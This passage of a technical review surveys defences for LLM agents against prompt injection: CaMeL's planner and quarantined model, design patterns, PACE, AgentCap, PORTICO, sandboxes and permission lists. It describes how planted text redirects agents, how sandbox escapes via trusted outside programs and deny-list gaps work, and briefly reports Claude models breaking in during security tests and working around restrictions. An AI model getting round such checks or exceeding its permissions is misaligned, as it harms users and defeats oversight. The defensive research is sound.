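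*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) presents CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that repairs a weakness in this design. Willison (2025) explains an example from the paper in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model can't read the notes, so the quarantined model has to find the address. Anyone who can write in the notes can plant an instruction that makes the quarantined model return a different address. The privileged model then sends the document to a stranger, using the same tools the user intended it to use.

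### One request, step by step

In CaMeL, the privileged model is a planner. It receives the user's words and descriptions of the tools, and it writes a complete program before any tool runs. For Bob's document, the program might look like this:

```
notes = find_meeting_notes()
title = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's e-mail address?", notes)
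document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(address, document)
```

The planner writes its program in a restricted version of Python because language models are already good at Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line.

The interpreter first fetches the notes and attaches tags that record where a value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). Next, it gives the notes to the quarantined model and requires each answer to have a certain format, such as an e-mail address. It stores the answers in `title` and `address` along with a record that they came from the notes. The planner never receives either value. The interpreter then fetches the document, which has its own tags.

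Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a short Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. A policy for `send_email` might require that the recipient be on a list of trusted addresses or be someone who may read the document. If the address fails, the software can ask the user. An instruction planted in the notes could change `address` but not the program's five lines, and the tags would show that the address came from the notes.

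CaMeL is short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning", but its capabilities are tags on data. They are more like the labels in information-flow control than the references in Caja or KeyKOS. The planner's variables do resemble references, since the planner can pass `address` to a tool without reading it. But whether the planner may send anything to that address depends on the policy, not on holding the variable.

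### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) divides CaMeL's guarantee into two parts. The first is control-flow integrity, meaning that the tool calls follow a plan based only on the user's request and other trusted information. The second is that the interpreter enforces the policies on every tool call.

Outside text can still influence which part of the plan runs. Suppose the plan is to e-mail the team if a meeting has been cancelled. A false calendar entry could trigger the e-mail, but it couldn't add a payment, because the plan contains no payment.

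Both parts of the guarantee concern prompt injection, and they offer less protection against a planner that misunderstands the request or has a goal of its own. In CaMeLoT, which extends CaMeL, any value that the planner writes directly into the program counts as trusted. If the planner wrote a stranger's address into the program, a check of the address's tag would not flag it. A policy that allows only a fixed list of recipients would still block the message.

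### False content, side channels and policies

Planted text can also change the content of an action the user wants. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, a false calendar entry can alter the message. The tool and recipient are both correct, and the boss is allowed to read the calendar. Tags that record where data came from and who may read it can't show whether the schedule is true.

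This problem is worse for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, because nearly every step depends on what the quarantined model outputs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a version of CaMeL for such agents. Fake cookie notices and slightly altered images still misled this version, even with added checks that compared several readings of the screen.

Data can also leak through a side channel, which is anything an outsider can observe besides the data a program openly sends. Suppose a plan requests a public web page once for every medical appointment in the user's calendar. None of the requests contains anything private, but the page's owner can count them. A policy that examined only the requests' arguments would allow them all. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that Python makes such flows hard to analyse, partly because an error can change which lines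 run next. It recommends a smaller language designed for security, with simple conditions and limits on how often a loop can repeat.

Someone also has to write the policies. The CaMeL paper says that CaMeL does not solve prompt injection. It notes that users have to specify and maintain policies, and that frequent requests for approval cause fatigue. Willison called CaMeL the first credible defence that didn't just add more AI, but he was "deeply nervous" about anything that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

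A policy that examines one call at a time also can't easily express a rule about the whole task. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of an assistant for a security team that must close or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. CaMeLoT converts the planner's program into a diagram of all the states the program could reach, and a standard checking tool searches the diagram for a path that breaks the rule. If the tool finds one, the planner gets a description of the path and tries to repair the program. This happens before any tool the program calls has run, so there is no half-finished work to undo. Because the diagram simplifies loops, CaMeLoT can reject a safe plan.

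### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee applies to a single agent. In many systems, one agent delegates parts of a job to others, and Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that such a system can be insecure even if every agent in it runs CaMeL. This is because each agent treats its caller as its user. If the calling agent includes outside text in its instructions, the tags marking that text as untrusted are lost, and the receiving agent's planner reads the text as part of a trusted request.

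The team, which includes CaMeL co-author Ilia Shumailov, fixed this with the multi-CaMeL protocol. An agent sends its instructions and any outside data through separate channels, so the receiving agent's planner gets the instructions but can't read the data. On a multi-agent version of the AgentDojo benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL.

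### What CaMeL costs

In two 2026 tests by other researchers, CaMeL stopped nearly all of the AgentDojo attacks tried but also prevented a lot of legitimate work. *Kairos* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded 28.3% of the time against an undefended agent and 0.4% against CaMeL. With no attack under way, the undefended agent completed 87.0% of its tasks and CaMeL 40.4%. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks.

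The planner has to write a correct program without seeing the data, which is difficult if, for example, the notes mention two people named Bob. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that agents completed less work with multi-CaMeL, but the loss tended to shrink as models improved and was modest with the strongest ones. They expect CaMeL to benefit in the same way as models get better at planning and programming.

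Planning only once saves computation. In the computer-use tests, CaMeL, which plans only once, had a token overhead of 1.88 times the undefended agent's use. A version based on Fides, the information-flow system that supplied FORGE's strict rules, had an overhead of 29.6 times because it called the planner again at every step with the full history.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, which uses a programming language's types to track permissions and doesn't need CaMeL's separate planner. It completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL. Only one attack counted as successful, because of a flaw in the benchmark's scoring. The user asked for one hotel, and the planted text recommended another. TACIT booked the right hotel, but its answer quoted reviews that mentioned the other one, and AgentDojo's scoring program checked for the attack by searching the answer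 for that name.

### Six ways to limit what outside text can do

CaMeL is the most elaborate of several designs that trade flexibility for security. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six, all meant to make it impossible for untrusted input to trigger a harmful action once the agent has read it. The team, which includes some of CaMeL's researchers, thinks general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current kinds of language models, so it proposes agents that can't do arbitrary tasks.

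| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from fixed actions and never receives their results | Nothing through the results | It can't use what an action returns |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | Change what goes into those calls | It can't choose new steps based on results |
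| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer for its own document | It can only do jobs that divide this way |
| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the text, and the planner handles its answers as variables | Change the value of a variable | The planner can't react to the content |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change values in the program | The planner must foresee the whole task |
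| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step but not the answer's wording | The model can't consult the original request |

The last pattern is for agents whose users may be attackers. For example, a car dealer's chatbot might turn a customer's question into a database query and then delete the question from its context. If the question included a demand for a huge discount, that demand is gone before the chatbot writes its offer.

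One of the team's ten case studies is an assistant that sorts a user's files. If the assistant has a shell, an attacker might use any file it reads to take control of the computer. Limiting it to fixed commands is safe, but loses most of the benefit of a model that understands vague requests. If the assistant plans in advance, it might commit to two harmless-looking commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. Planted text could still make it find confidential files and move them to a public folder. The best design gives each file to a separate model that can only answer yes or no or choose a category. Malicious text in a file can then cause that file to be misplaced, but can't affect the others.

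How much a pattern limits an agent depends on the agent's job. An e-mail assistant can usually choose its tools without reading a stranger's message, so it loses little by planning in advance. A database assistant loses more, because it can no longer check whether its first results answer the question.

The restrictions on answers must also be tight enough to keep out harmful instructions. For a programming agent, the team suggests having a quarantined model convert outside documentation into a strict list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubted that this was safe, because even a short name can suggest a harmful action to the model that reads it.

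### Planning before choosing the tools

CaMeL's planner trusts the descriptions of its tools, which is risky if the tools come from unknown suppliers. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues) showed that a taxi app's description could make the planner of an earlier system, IsolateGPT, leave out a competitor's app.

ACE's planner therefore doesn't receive any app descriptions. For a request to e-mail a file, it defines two abstract apps, a file reader and an e-mail sender, and writes a program that uses them. ACE then looks for an installed app to fill each role, judging each pairing of app and role separately so that one app's description can't affect the choice of another. It runs each chosen app in its own container, with only the access the app needs.

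Before anything runs, ACE also checks where data could go. The user or developer gives data and apps labels such as "medical" or "financial", and ACE rejects a plan that could send data to an app without the right label. For example, a loop might send the contents of a variable to a website and then load the user's bank details into that variable, so the details leak only on the second pass. ACE finds this leak because it repeats its analysis of the loop until the labels stop changing. It also treats anything a program does inside an "if" statement as dependent on the condition, because a program can copy a secret by testing one character at a time.

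ACE ran none of the attackers' apps in the 1,054 cases of InjecAgent, a benchmark for prompt injection. In 2,000 trials on another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, it ran an attacker's app three times. Each time, the app suited the user's task and the planted text had played no part. ACE called the right app in about 84% of the InjecAgent cases with GPT-4o and about 60% with two other models. This is a weak measure of usefulness, because the apps were simple simulations and nobody checked their output. On harder tasks from another test suite, ACE got the right final result in 80% to 100% of cases with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Each request took 11 to 21 seconds and cost between 1 and 55 cents.

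The ACE paper warns that ACE has no formal guarantee of privacy, because its plans are written in Python and nobody has proved that the analysis covers everything Python can do. Both this paper and *Operationalizing CaMeL* suggest using a purpose-built language instead.

### Comparing each call with the request

Other systems let the agent read, think and change its plan as usual, then check each call just before it takes effect. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the check has to come so late. Suppose two add-ons for an assistant contain the same code for sending e-mail, but one add-on's written instructions tell the model to use a fixed template and the other's tell it to copy a password into the message. Someone reviewing the code couldn't tell the add-ons apart, but a check can detect the difference once the model proposes an actual message.

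PACE makes two checks on a call the model proposes. The first searches a graph of where data has travelled for any path from a secret or an untrusted source to a harmful effect. The second lists the call's effects, including which resource it changes and whether the change is permanent, and compares them with what the user's request authorises. PACE derives this authority from the request alone, so nothing the model reads or writes can extend it. The comparison doesn't depend on why the model proposed the call, so it can also catch some of the agent's own mistakes.

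The table gives results on AgentDojo. Each model's attack figures are for the group of attacks that worked best against it, so they are higher than an average over all attacks would be.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded: no defence | CaMeL | PACE | Tasks completed: no defence | CaMeL | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 48.0% | 0.3% | 0% | 62.6% | 35.1% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.8% | 28.1% | 5.1% | 75.7% | 60.0% | 75.3% |
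| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 36.1% | 8.1% | 73.8% | 57.0% | 72.1% |

CaMeL's figures for two of the models are far worse here than in *Kairos* or *SecureClaw*. Attacks on the agent's answer rather than its tool calls may explain some of the difference, since a policy on tool calls wouldn't stop them.

Li, Wang and colleagues' security theorem, which concerns data paths, covers a stricter version of PACE than the one in these tests. The stricter version always enforces both checks. The tested version can restore a call that the path check blocked if the effect check accepts it, and it can run a repaired call without checking it again. In a separate experiment on a smaller set of AgentDojo tasks, each check alone stopped every attack, but the path check cut the share of completed tasks from 76.8% to 13.6%, while the effect check cut it only to 64.6%. The tested version's good results therefore came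 mostly from the effect check.

### A permission for each request

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses something closer to a classic capability. When an agent tries to call a tool, AgentCap's software either refuses or issues a digitally signed token that can't be forged. The token names the agent, action, resource, session and stated purpose, and limits how long and how often the agent can use it. In the paper's banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment, and the agent must already hold a token for checking the balance.

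AgentCap also traces where important arguments come from. It refuses the token if a payment's recipient appears only in untrusted text, but allows the payment if the recipient also appears in the user's request. This addresses the confused deputy problem, because a bill can no longer make the assistant pay an account that the user never mentioned. An agent can pass a token to another agent in the same session, but can't broaden its permitted action, extend its time limit or raise its number of uses.

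The agent's trust score is 0.8 by default, and each refusal multiplies it by 0.7. After two refusals the agent can no longer change anything, and after three it loses all its permissions. This limits an attacker's attempts to find a gap, but an attacker could presumably also shut down a helpful assistant by planting text that triggers refusals.

On AgentDojo, AgentCap reduced the attack success rate from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. Under attack, the agents completed about 75% of their tasks with both models, roughly as many as without AgentCap. With no attack, AgentCap lowered task completion by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, the attack success rate fell from 23.2% to 8.6% with GPT-4o and from 12.0% to zero with GPT-5.4. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

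Some of the attacks that still worked with GPT-4o only changed the agent's answer. The others used an argument that the policy didn't protect, or text from a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao call these "policy gaps rather than enforcement failures". The distinction helps whoever has to fix the system, but the loss to the data's owner is the same.

### Permissions that end with their purpose

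An agent may stop needing a permission soon after receiving it. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) addresses this problem in coding agents with a system called PORTICO. In one example, an agent has to add a time limit to a program's interface. It starts with access to the interface file and its tests. It later needs to edit a second file, which the task's written contract allows on request. PORTICO gives the agent a handle for that file, much like an entry in a C-list, and cancels the handle when the tests pass. PORTICO runs the tests itself, so the agent can't extend or end the permission just by writing that the job is done.

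To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both did equally well until the permission should have ended. PORTICO then blocked all ten attempts to reuse it, while the other version allowed all ten. In six further cases, a model received a misleading instruction to change a file, alter a git repository or contact a server using an old permission. PORTICO prevented all six effects, and the version without revocation prevented none.

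The agents also finished less work. On tasks that required temporary access to other files, PORTICO completed 87%, compared with 97% for an ordinary allow list that left more files open throughout. With only the initial permissions and no way to request more, the agent completed 21%. In additional tests on real software projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 tasks, while the version without revocation completed all 42. Some contracts withdrew a permission too early, and some agents didn't ask for it again. Santos-Grueiro argues that people can at least see when a task is unfinished, but may not notice permissions left in place after a task succeeds.

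PORTICO made no forbidden changes in any of the main tests, but the same contract defined both what it blocked and what counted as forbidden, so the tests would not have revealed a mistake in the contract. The tests of old permissions are stronger evidence because their scoring used separate files that PORTICO never read. Revocation stops a handle from working, but the contents of a confidential file the agent has already read may remain in its input.

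### How much the tests prove

Most of these results come from attacks written before the defence existed, whereas a real attacker can study the defence and try again. Of the four later systems, only PACE faced attacks that adapted to it. A program had up to 50 attempts at each of 30 attacks, all aimed at actions that the user's request didn't authorise. Without a defence, 21 of the attacks succeeded. Nine of those succeeded only after the program had rewritten the planted text, so a test with fixed text would have missed them. With PACE, none of the 30 succeeded, although the model proposed the attacker's action 157 times. With only 30 attacks, this result is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 11.4%.

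*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, tested CaMeL with five models, and fewer than 7% of attacks succeeded with any of them. CaMeL's structure also gives reason to expect it to hold up, since no rewording of the meeting notes can reach the planner. But a structural defence can still have a hole that standard attacks don't find. When every agent in a group ran CaMeL separately, benchmark attacks succeeded only 0.2% of the time, although Peters-Gill and colleagues had already built an attack that took over one of the agents.

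Good results also depend on good policies. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's policies from the benchmark's tool descriptions and user tasks, then left them unchanged during the tests. This tests enforcement fairly, but a company would have to write its policies without knowing what its employees will ask the agent to do.

Planning in advance, like AgentDojo's tool filter, works worst when the steps depend on what the agent reads. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with many tasks that change as the agent works, tested several defences on GPT-4o, and all of them sharply reduced the number of tasks the agent completed. The best performer, a model trained to resist planted instructions, completed 53.4% of tasks under attack, and 9.0% of attacks succeeded. On AgentDojo, the figures were about 80% and 1.9%.

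When Li, Wang and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDyn, it completed no tasks with two models and 3.75% of them with the third. PACE completed between 60% and 74%, almost as many as an undefended agent, because its agent can read each result before deciding what to do next. But in the smaller experiment that tested PACE's parts separately, it cut the share of completed AgentDyn tasks from 66.7% to 33.3%, so the reduction varies a lot with the choice of tasks.

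Checking calls against the request also works only if the request is specific. If a user writes "do whatever Alice's e-mail asks", the request doesn't specify which actions are acceptable. A gate can refuse every action, ask the user about each one, or in effect let the e-mail's contents determine what is allowed.

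## What does a sandbox add to a list of permitted actions?

A sandbox lets a command start, then blocks particular effects, such as opening a file or connecting to a server, when a process attempts them. A gate has to predict an action's effect before the action runs, usually from the text of a call.

This works because ordinary programs can't reach the disk or the network directly. They have to send a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel can refuse. In the earlier example, a command counted words and used `>` to save the result in `total.txt`. To block that write, a gate has to detect the `>`. In a read-only sandbox, the kernel refuses to open `total.txt` for writing, whether the request comes from a `>`, a program's own output option or a script that the command started.

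NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends operating-system controls because the kernel's limits apply to a command and every program it starts. An agent's software can inspect the command before it runs, but can't track the programs that the command starts.

*Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) specifies such a sandbox in four lines. Let *P* be the process that the agent starts together with all its descendants, *W* the project folder, *R* a set of read-only places and *T* a time limit:

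`writes(P) ⊆ W`
`reads(P) ⊆ W ∪ R`
`net(P) = ∅`
`time(P) ≤ T`

The specification limits effects directly, as the definition of containment does, without mentioning any commands. It can therefore handle a command like `pytest`, whose effect depends on the project's own code. Inside this sandbox, the tests could still wreck the project folder, but they couldn't change a file elsewhere or send anything out.

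A sandbox is a kind of allow list, but it lists the locations an agent can access instead of the commands it can run. This list is easier to write because any number of programs can change a file, but all of them have to go through the kernel. The kernel both checks the file and opens it, so no second program can interpret the file's name differently.

Some sandbox designs can bring back the problem of input being read a second time after it has been checked. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox that leaves fixed rules to the kernel and refers other decisions, such as whether a process may contact a particular server, to a supervising program. If the supervisor only checked the address and let the kernel continue, the kernel would read the address from the process's memory again, and the process could have changed it in the meantime. Sandlock instead copies the address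 once, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself.

### File and network limits

A coding agent usually needs to write in its project folder and read a few things elsewhere. NVIDIA's security testers consider it mandatory to block writes outside the folder, partly because some files outside it run automatically. A shell, for instance, runs its settings file whenever the user opens a terminal, so an agent that changed this file could have its commands run later, outside the sandbox. The testers recommend blocking reads outside the folder too, but don't consider it mandatory. This difference makes sense if the network limits are tight, since an agent that can't send data out can do less with what it reads.

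*Flowsh* (2026), a shell for AI agents, makes only the permitted folders available inside the sandbox. It also clears the settings that a program normally inherits from the user's session, which often include passwords and access keys. NVIDIA recommends starting with none of these secrets and supplying only those the task needs, preferably as short-lived keys that the agent can't read directly.

The simplest network limit is to allow no connections. According to *Shall We Approve?* (2026), Codex disables the network by default, while Claude Code's sandbox admits only approved domains. Flowsh allows network access only through a proxy, a program that forwards permitted traffic and blocks the rest. This closes the gap Anthropic warned about between the web-fetching tool and the shell.

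A task's needs can also change as it runs. Installing a project's software usually requires the network, but testing it may not. With Sandlock, the agent's software can withdraw network access when the test program starts. The sandbox's limits provide the protection. Wang and Zheng warn that recognising a program by name is only a signal for tightening those limits, because hostile code can rename a tool or include its own version.

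A sandbox can also give the person approving a command better information. Caper, the system described in *Shall We Approve?*, saves a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command there without a network connection and holds back its output. It records which programs start, which files they touch and which servers they try to contact. The approver can read this record before deciding. In the word-counting example, the record would show the change to `total.txt`. The network stays off because Caper can restore files from the snapshot but can't recall data that has left the container.

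### When approval switches the sandbox off

Li tested Codex's sandbox separately from its gate. The first group in the table is the 55 commands in which a permitted program does something harmful. The last group is 28 commands that change files in the project folder, including eight aimed at git's internal files.

| Test commands | Changed files in read-only sandbox | Changed files in sandbox that permits project edits | Allowed with matching rules, sandbox off |
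|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted programs (55) | 0 | 4 | 39 |
| Published attacks (33) | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Changes to the project (28) | 0 | 20 | 15 |

The read-only sandbox prevented every lasting file change without any information about the programs' options. The strictest of the eight gates allowed nine of the 55 tests that used permitted programs. The comparison slightly favours the sandbox, because Li counted only lasting file changes in the sandbox tests but also counted starting an unlisted program as a violation in the gate tests.

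The last column shows what happened when a developer kept the read-only setting but added allow rules so that the agent could inspect files without asking. If every part of a command matched an allow rule, Codex ran the command without a sandbox, so the rules also let the agent write files. Li confirmed this in ten live runs, five with each of two models. Codex never started the sandbox, and the prohibited effect occurred in all ten runs.

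Codex had used one decision to determine both whether to ask the user about a command and what the command could access once it ran. Li's design rule is that approval must never loosen the sandbox. ShellPlan, Li's gate, follows this rule by leaving the computer's sandbox settings unchanged. If a list permits too much, the sandbox still limits the damage.

The rule is inconvenient when a legitimate command needs something that the sandbox forbids. NVIDIA would let a user approve a one-time exception, such as a single network connection, and would let companies set prohibitions that no user can override. This is looser than Li's rule but still much safer than what Codex did, because an exception for one connection leaves the limits on files in place.

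### Harm within the limits

The sandbox that permitted project edits blocked all eight attempts to change git's internal files. But it permitted all 20 changes to ordinary project files, including deletions, because a coding agent has to be able to edit the project. Codex's separate check for dangerous commands classed 27 of these 28 commands as safe to run without asking the user. In a larger set of 968 attack commands, the sandbox prevented every change outside the project folder.

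NVIDIA says that operating-system limits should make blocks on particular commands redundant, except as a safeguard against a misconfigured sandbox. This is reasonable for damage outside the project folder. But a developer who could lose a day's unsaved work inside the folder still needs a check on commands before they run, or a good backup.

Network limits have the same weakness. In the vendor case, the office assistant is supposed to send mail, so its sandbox has to permit connections to the mail service. A message goes to the same server whether it contains a harmless summary or the confidential file. Wang and Zheng note more generally that an agent may have a good reason to contact a permitted network address, but an attacker may also be able to receive data through it.

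Sandlock can apply finer rules, such as letting a program fetch pages from one part of a website but not submit anything. But most web traffic is encrypted, so Sandlock must first decrypt it, which requires the programs in the sandbox to accept a security certificate. Even then, a rule that lets a program post messages to a service doesn't limit what the messages contain.

A single sandbox also can't break up Willison's lethal trifecta if one step needs all three parts. Wang and Zheng suggest dividing the work between several sandboxes. The stage that reads the untrusted content could run without a network connection, while the stage with a connection never receives that content. The dual LLM pattern divides an assistant in a similar way, and Sandlock lets the kernel enforce the division. The developer still has to decide what may pass from one stage to the next.

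### Programs outside the sandbox

In July 2026, researchers at the security company Pillar published a series on seven ways past the protections of four coding tools: Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) explains that in almost every case the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load or treat as safe, and did not have to break the sandbox itself.

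A developer's editor, for example, may run outside the sandbox and read files in the project folder that specify how to build or test the project. Some of these files contain commands or name programs to start. The sandbox allows the agent to write such a file because the agent has permission to change files in that folder. The editor later reads the file and runs those commands or programs with the user's full rights.

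This is the same second-reader problem as script gadgets on web pages. The condition `writes(P) ⊆ W` in the specification above remains true throughout. The editor does the damage, and none of the specification's four lines applies to it because it isn't a descendant of the agent's process.

The Pillar series also covers background services that run with broad rights on the developer's computer. If an agent can send requests to such a service, the service may act as a confused deputy, doing things that the sandbox forbids the agent to do. Another weakness came from a sandbox whose deny list did not cover some features of the operating system.

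Developers had fixed five of the seven problems by the time the series appeared. Google gave the two in Antigravity a lower priority because an attacker would first have to trick the user or get them to trust a malicious project. Pillar has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells software that monitors what outside programs do with an agent's files. But the published fixes support its findings, and Li found a related flaw in Codex, which ran a git command outside the sandbox at start-up, even in read-only mode.

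NVIDIA recommends running the whole editor and all its helper programs inside the sandbox. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) similarly warns that a sandbox no longer gives complete protection once an agent can reach a helper outside it. The paper cites NemoClaw as a design that avoids most of this problem by putting the entire agent in a sandbox. NVIDIA also recommends blocking agents from changing any file that configures the agent or its extensions, even if the user approves. But someone has to identify those files, and a new extension may act on a file that nobody thought to protect.

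Developers eventually take the finished project out of the sandbox to use it. If they run it on their own computers without checking the agent's changes, the code runs with their permissions, and the sandbox no longer restricts it.

### Flaws and wrong settings

Many sandboxes share a kernel with the rest of the computer, so a flaw in the kernel can let a process escape. Sandlock's protection, for example, relies on the kernel having no such flaws. NVIDIA recommends a virtual machine, which has its own kernel, and argues that the delay it adds is often small compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model. But the delays add up when an agent runs dozens of commands a minute and starts a new sandbox for each one. Wang and Zheng measured that Sandlock starts in about 6 milliseconds and a Docker container in about 300.

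A wrong setting can remove a sandbox's protection even when the software has no flaw. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) concludes that four break-ins by Claude models during security tests would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Software can catch some of these mistakes. Sandlock checks which protections the kernel supports and does not run if essential ones are missing.

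Such mistakes matter even when nobody is attacking the agent. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions while doing its assigned tasks.

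## Who writes the list, and does it stay correct?

A coding agent's developers supply its default rules, programmers add a few lines to a project's settings file, and users add more as they work, often by clicking "don't ask again". A June 2026 study by Chen and Lin measured how well programmers write deny lists.

### What real deny lists miss

Chen and Lin tested 1,709 deny lists, with a total of 13,332 rules, that programmers had published on GitHub for Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. They had to infer what each programmer wanted, so if a list blocked at least one command that reads a certain kind of file, they assumed the programmer wanted to stop the agent from reading such files. They then searched a standard Linux system for other commands that could do the same thing and that the list didn't block.

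To find these commands, the researchers used a language model to suggest, from each program's documentation, what the program could do. Their software tested every suggestion in a sandbox and counted only those that had the expected effect. For each of seven file operations, including reading, writing and deleting, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists that targeted it missed at least one command. The true shares may be higher, since the model probably didn't find every command. The search took three hours and cost $25 in model fees, so an attacker who had read a project's list could look for gaps just as cheaply.

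Repairing the lists would take a lot of work. On average, a list needed 217 more commands to block reading completely, 97 to block writing and 54 to block deletion.

Chen and Lin found evidence for two reasons that lists miss programs. One is that list writers don't know all the commands. For most operations, lists were more likely to miss less widely used programs, although popularity made little difference for deletion. The other is that list writers leave useful programs off on purpose. Programs that could perform several of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for programs that could perform only one. This evidence is weaker, because a program that can do more things has more chances to get past a list, whatever the list writer intended.

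An allow list removes the first cause, because its gate refuses unfamiliar commands by default or requires approval for them, but it doesn't remove the second. Whoever writes the list permits a program because it has good uses, whether by leaving it off a deny list or putting it on an allow list. The agent then gets the program's harmful uses too, which is how permitted programs did damage in Li's tests of command gates.

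### How allow lists grow

If an allow list omits a harmless command, the user gets a prompt whenever the agent needs it. Many users eventually make the permission permanent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A command may therefore be on the list only because a user was tired of being interrupted.

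These entries are often very broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for the shell by June 2026. According to Anthropic, 5% allow every shell command, and another 43% allow a whole programming language such as Python, which it considers essentially equivalent. A rule for Python covers any Python program, including one the agent has just written.

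Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a language model that judges each action. In this mode, Claude Code ignores allow rules that it recognises as broad enough to run any code, because they would let commands skip the classifier. It uses a list to recognise these rules, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that "any list will inevitably be incomplete". Chen and Lin found that the list omitted a standard text-processing program that can start a shell, and reported the gap to Anthropic.

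A project's own files can also supply permissions. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 public projects with settings for coding agents. In 165 of them (6.2%), the settings or add-on instructions approved broad use of the shell or similar tools in advance. In 260 projects, the files named a package of tools without specifying its version. A later installation may then fetch different code under the same name, and an allow rule for that name would still match. The researchers didn't measure how agents applied these settings.

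Even specialists can misread a rule. The file search program `find` can start other programs, so Kapner and colleagues' scanner treated a general rule allowing `find` as permission to run anything. However, Claude Code excludes those uses of `find` from such a rule. A second program the team wrote to check the scanner had the same error. Correcting it removed 62 findings.

An entry can also become unsafe without anyone editing it, for example when a listed domain expires. Roth and colleagues found expired domains in websites' Content Security Policies. In 2025 Salesforce patched a similar flaw, called ForcedLeak. A domain on its list of trusted sites had expired, and a new owner could have received customer data from Salesforce's AI agents (Infosecurity Magazine, *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*; Salesforce Ben).

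### What a 93% approval rate can show

Chen and Lin's figure that users approve 93% of requests comes from Anthropic's account of how it built auto mode. Anthropic doesn't say what period the figure covers, how many users it includes or how it was measured. In August 2026, Anthropic gave a newer figure of 97%.

Neither figure measures how many dangerous requests get through. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. A perfect reviewer would reject only those ten and approve 99%. A reviewer who approves 93% rejects 70 requests, which could include all ten dangerous ones or none. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't approve everything, but a plan gives them more to disagree with than a routine command does.

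Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, it changed the text of one approval prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the study to justify making auto mode the default. Real users may well be more careful, but they would have to be several times more careful to match the classifier. In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier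 identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

The prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and found that user review was a contributing factor in 105. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making clear how it would affect files.

Letting people set rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or refused each action. Another group first chose "allow",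 "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. The group with rules blocked 39.6% of the actions that went beyond the task, while the group that decided case by case blocked 59.6%.

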